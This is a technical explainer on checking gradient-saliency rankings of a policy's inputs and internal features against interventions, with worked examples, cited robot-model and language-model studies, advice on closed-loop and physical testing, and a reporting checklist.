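In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used random controls on robot models. They ranked internal features by activity, but the same design works for ranking inputs by gradient saliency. They obtained the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. They set one feature at a time to zero while the robot worked on simulated tasks.

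In the OpenVLA model, intervening on the five features whose activity changed most distinctively at key moments of a movement lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. With the same intervention on random features, the success rate was 68.7%. Intervening on features chosen for high average activity lowered it by only about 4 points, so the choice of ranking mattered.

An intervention can be too strong to compare rankings, as happened with a second model, π0.5. Removing the top features of any of the three rankings from the part of the model that generates actions cut success from 96% to between 0% and 15%. Removing random features did much less damage, so all three rankings were better than chance, but the test could not show which was best. Reducing a feature's activity instead of removing it gave intermediate results, though only over a narrow range.

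Success rates can also miss changes in behaviour. Jin and colleagues made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in another by amplifying single features, but the robot still succeeded in every trial. One of the two features came from the random sample, so a single random feature is not a safe control.

### Why one correlation is not enough

Suppose an analyst ranks five features by gradient, replaces each one, and records the average change in the action as a percentage of the action's range.

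| Feature | Rank by gradient | Change in the action | Rank by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1% | 4 |
| B | 2 | 20% | 1 |
| C | 3 | 15% | 2 |
| D | 4 | 10% | 3 |
| E | 5 | 0.5% | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of features,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\,(9+1+1+1+0)}{5 \times 24} = 0.4 .$$

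The correlation of 0.4 suggests moderate agreement even though the top-ranked feature, A, has almost no effect, as would happen if the policy's output rippled rapidly but only slightly as A changed. The correlation would also be 0.4 if the effects had ranked 1, 5, 2, 3, 4, although the gradient ranking would then have put the most important feature first. With only five features, about 26% of random orders would score 0.4 or higher.

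The table assumes that the changes in the action add up. A top-$k$ test, which replaces the first $k$ features together, reveals the error in this assumption.

| Features replaced | Top features by gradient | Average over random sets | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 21% | 18.6% | 35% |
| 3 | 36% | 27.9% | 45% |
| 4 | 46% | 37.2% | 46% |

The gradient does far worse than random at choosing one feature, but better than random at choosing three. An analyst who reported only the result for three would miss that A contributes 1 of the 36 points, so the report should also give the effect of each feature separately.

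Two studies of language models have compared such rankings with interventions. Both rank internal features, so they offer only an analogy to ranking a policy's inputs. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a model that answers "True" or "False" after an instruction to deceive. They ranked its features by the average absolute gradient of the difference between the two answers' logits, which is the same score a saliency ranking uses. Removing the top 16 of 16,384 features changed 5.4% of the answers, compared with 0.8% for 16 random features.

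The gradient was therefore informative, but it missed features with larger effects. Intervening on sixteen features that ranked high both by gradient and in a probe, a simple classifier that predicts truth from the model's activity, changed 12.1% of the answers. Intervening on features selected by the probe's weights and each feature's activity changed 17.6%. This is probably partly because removing a feature changes the output by roughly its gradient times its activity, so a feature with a large gradient has little effect if it is rarely active. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the interventions had not simply broken it.

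Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for their influence on whether a film review seems positive. They then changed each feature and measured the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". For a linear classifier, where SHAP and the gradient-based scores coincide, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction.

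For a non-linear classifier, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the sizes of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, and the compressor study was weak because it relied on such agreement. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores were for a small classifier trained on GPT-2's features, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2 itself. An analyst studying a policy can avoid this problem by computing the gradients and running the interventions on the same network.

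### Features that back each other up

Suppose a policy uses the median of three pressure sensors that nearly agree. The slope is 1 for the sensor in the middle and 0 for the other two, so each sensor's slope averages about one third. If the analyst gives one sensor a very wrong value, the median moves only slightly, to one of the two good readings. Testing the sensors one at a time would therefore suggest that the policy ignores pressure, even though the median is far too high when two sensors read far too high.

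To detect such cases, the analyst replaces features $i$ and $j$ together and compares the joint loss $L_{ij}$ with the separate ones:

$$I_{ij} = L_i + L_j - L_{ij}.$$

A negative value means that removing both features lowers the success rate by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, usually because either feature can substitute for the other. Kim and Park averaged this quantity over many combinations of the remaining features. It was negative for about 31% of pairs from different phases of a task. In those pairs, having the later input raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points if the earlier one was available and by 8.2 points if it was not. Part of this difference comes from selecting the pairs for this pattern, but the average was still negative in new runs on 38 pairs.

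Joint tests can understate the influence of features whose effects cancel. Tiwari and colleagues removed up to 126 features that ranked high on both their lists. Removing 96 changed 31% of the answers, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the answer the other way. A small joint effect therefore doesn't prove that every feature in the group is inert.

Testing every pair of inputs is manageable with nine inputs (36 pairs) but harder with 64 (2,016 pairs). It makes sense to start with pairs that are strongly correlated or that measure the same quantity by design.

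### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy needs two versions of the one-step test. In the first, the analyst keeps the hidden state from the real run and changes the feature only at the current step, which measures the response to a momentary error. In the second, the analyst replays the recorded run with the feature changed at every step, so the network recomputes its hidden state. This measures the response to a lasting error.

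In the earlier policy whose memory is a running average of $x$, raising $x$ by 1 for a single step changes the action by 0.1, while raising $y$ by 1 changes it by 0.3. If $x$ stays raised for four steps, the action changes by 0.34, which is more than the effect of $y$, and after 20 steps it changes by 0.88. The analyst should therefore report how long each change lasted. After $x$ returns to normal, the effect takes 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size, so the analyst has to keep recording after the intervention ends.

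If the analyst swaps in only the current reading from another run, the policy's memory still reflects the old readings, and the two may never occur together. Copying the feature's recent history as well avoids a sudden jump that the real sensor would not produce. Malili's policies had no hidden state, but some received several recent readings at once, and Malili moved the reported position in all of them together.

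### Impossible states, compensation and safety

A policy may react strongly to an altered state only because that state is unlike any it has visited. To check for this, the analyst can measure the distance from each altered state to the nearest visited one and report the effects separately for near and far states. If replacing a feature has an effect only in the far states, the result is more informative about how the policy behaves under faults than about how it behaves in normal operation.

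A small loss of return does not show that the policy does not use a feature, because the policy may compensate. Kim and Park examined 29 pairs of inputs in which one could stand in for the other. In 81% of them, the later input made up for the loss of the earlier one, and in 62.5% it did so without bringing the arm back towards its original path. The closed-loop test should therefore record what the policy did as well as whether it succeeded.

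Closed-loop tests also need many runs. Suppose a replacement lowers the success rate from 80% to 70%. With 100 independent runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way from that difference. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 570 runs of each version.

Checking the largest compressor policy would take 20 simulated days for each of the nine inputs, plus 20 with no input changed. At one decision every five seconds, that is about 3.5 million decisions, which would take about 720 times the computation of the gradient ranking, not counting the simulator. This may still be practical for a small network, but not for a large robot model.

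Many of these tests would be unsafe on a physical system. Jin and colleagues limited the strength of their interventions on a real robot arm because stronger ones had made behaviour collapse in simulation and could have caused large movements near people. An operator can measure one-step effects without this risk by running a copy of the policy on live readings, with its inputs altered and its outputs disconnected.

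Closed-loop tests should start in a simulator. Any that move to the real plant need small interventions, independent limits on the action, and a way to stop immediately. Some faults are too dangerous to try on the real plant, so the evidence for those has to come from simulation, and the analyst should say so.

### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. The items include the exact output the scores explain, the definition of a feature, the baseline, what replaces a missing feature, the random seeds, and the results of checks on random networks. Studies of policies that act over time need further items.

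| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Action output, how several outputs were combined, units and scaling |
| States | Visited or random, number of separate runs, source of any hidden state |
| Prediction | The expected result and pass mark, with proof that they came before the test |
| Replacement | Type, size, duration, and how far altered states lie from visited ones |
| Effects | Change in the action for each feature, with its direction, and loss of return |
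| Groups | Which features were replaced together, and why |
| Controls | Results for random sets, an irrelevant input and random networks |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, number of runs and number of comparisons |
| Gaps | Failed predictions, features not tested and tests that were unsafe |

The analyst should compute the intervals by resampling whole runs, for the same reason as in the ranking. If the conclusion is about tasks in general, the analyst should resample tasks, as Kim and Park did with their 30 tasks.

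The number of comparisons matters because some will look significant by chance. If nine irrelevant inputs are tested independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. After Xie and Al-Moubayed corrected for multiple comparisons, only 6 of their 15 main correlations remained significant.

### What the gradient still saves

A gradient ranking is most useful for deciding which inputs to test first. An analyst can compute it from recorded states and the network alone, before building a simulator or experimenting on the plant. It also covers every input at once, which matters most for images, where replacing 150,000 pixel values one at a time is impractical.

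In the earlier example of 64 inputs and 800 states, replacing each input separately takes 52,000 policy runs, including one for each unaltered state. The analyst can instead compute the gradients, which takes at most 4,800 runs, then replace each of the top ten inputs separately and the other 54 all at once. The replacements and the unaltered states take 9,600 runs, which brings the total to at most 14,400. In closed loop, the number of conditions falls from 65 to 12.

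This plan can work despite mistakes in the ranking. If an inert feature is among the top ten, the analyst runs one unnecessary test. Replacing the other 54 features together will normally reveal whether an important one is among them, unless its effect cancels against another's. The analyst can then find a single important feature in about six rounds by repeatedly splitting the group in half and testing each half.
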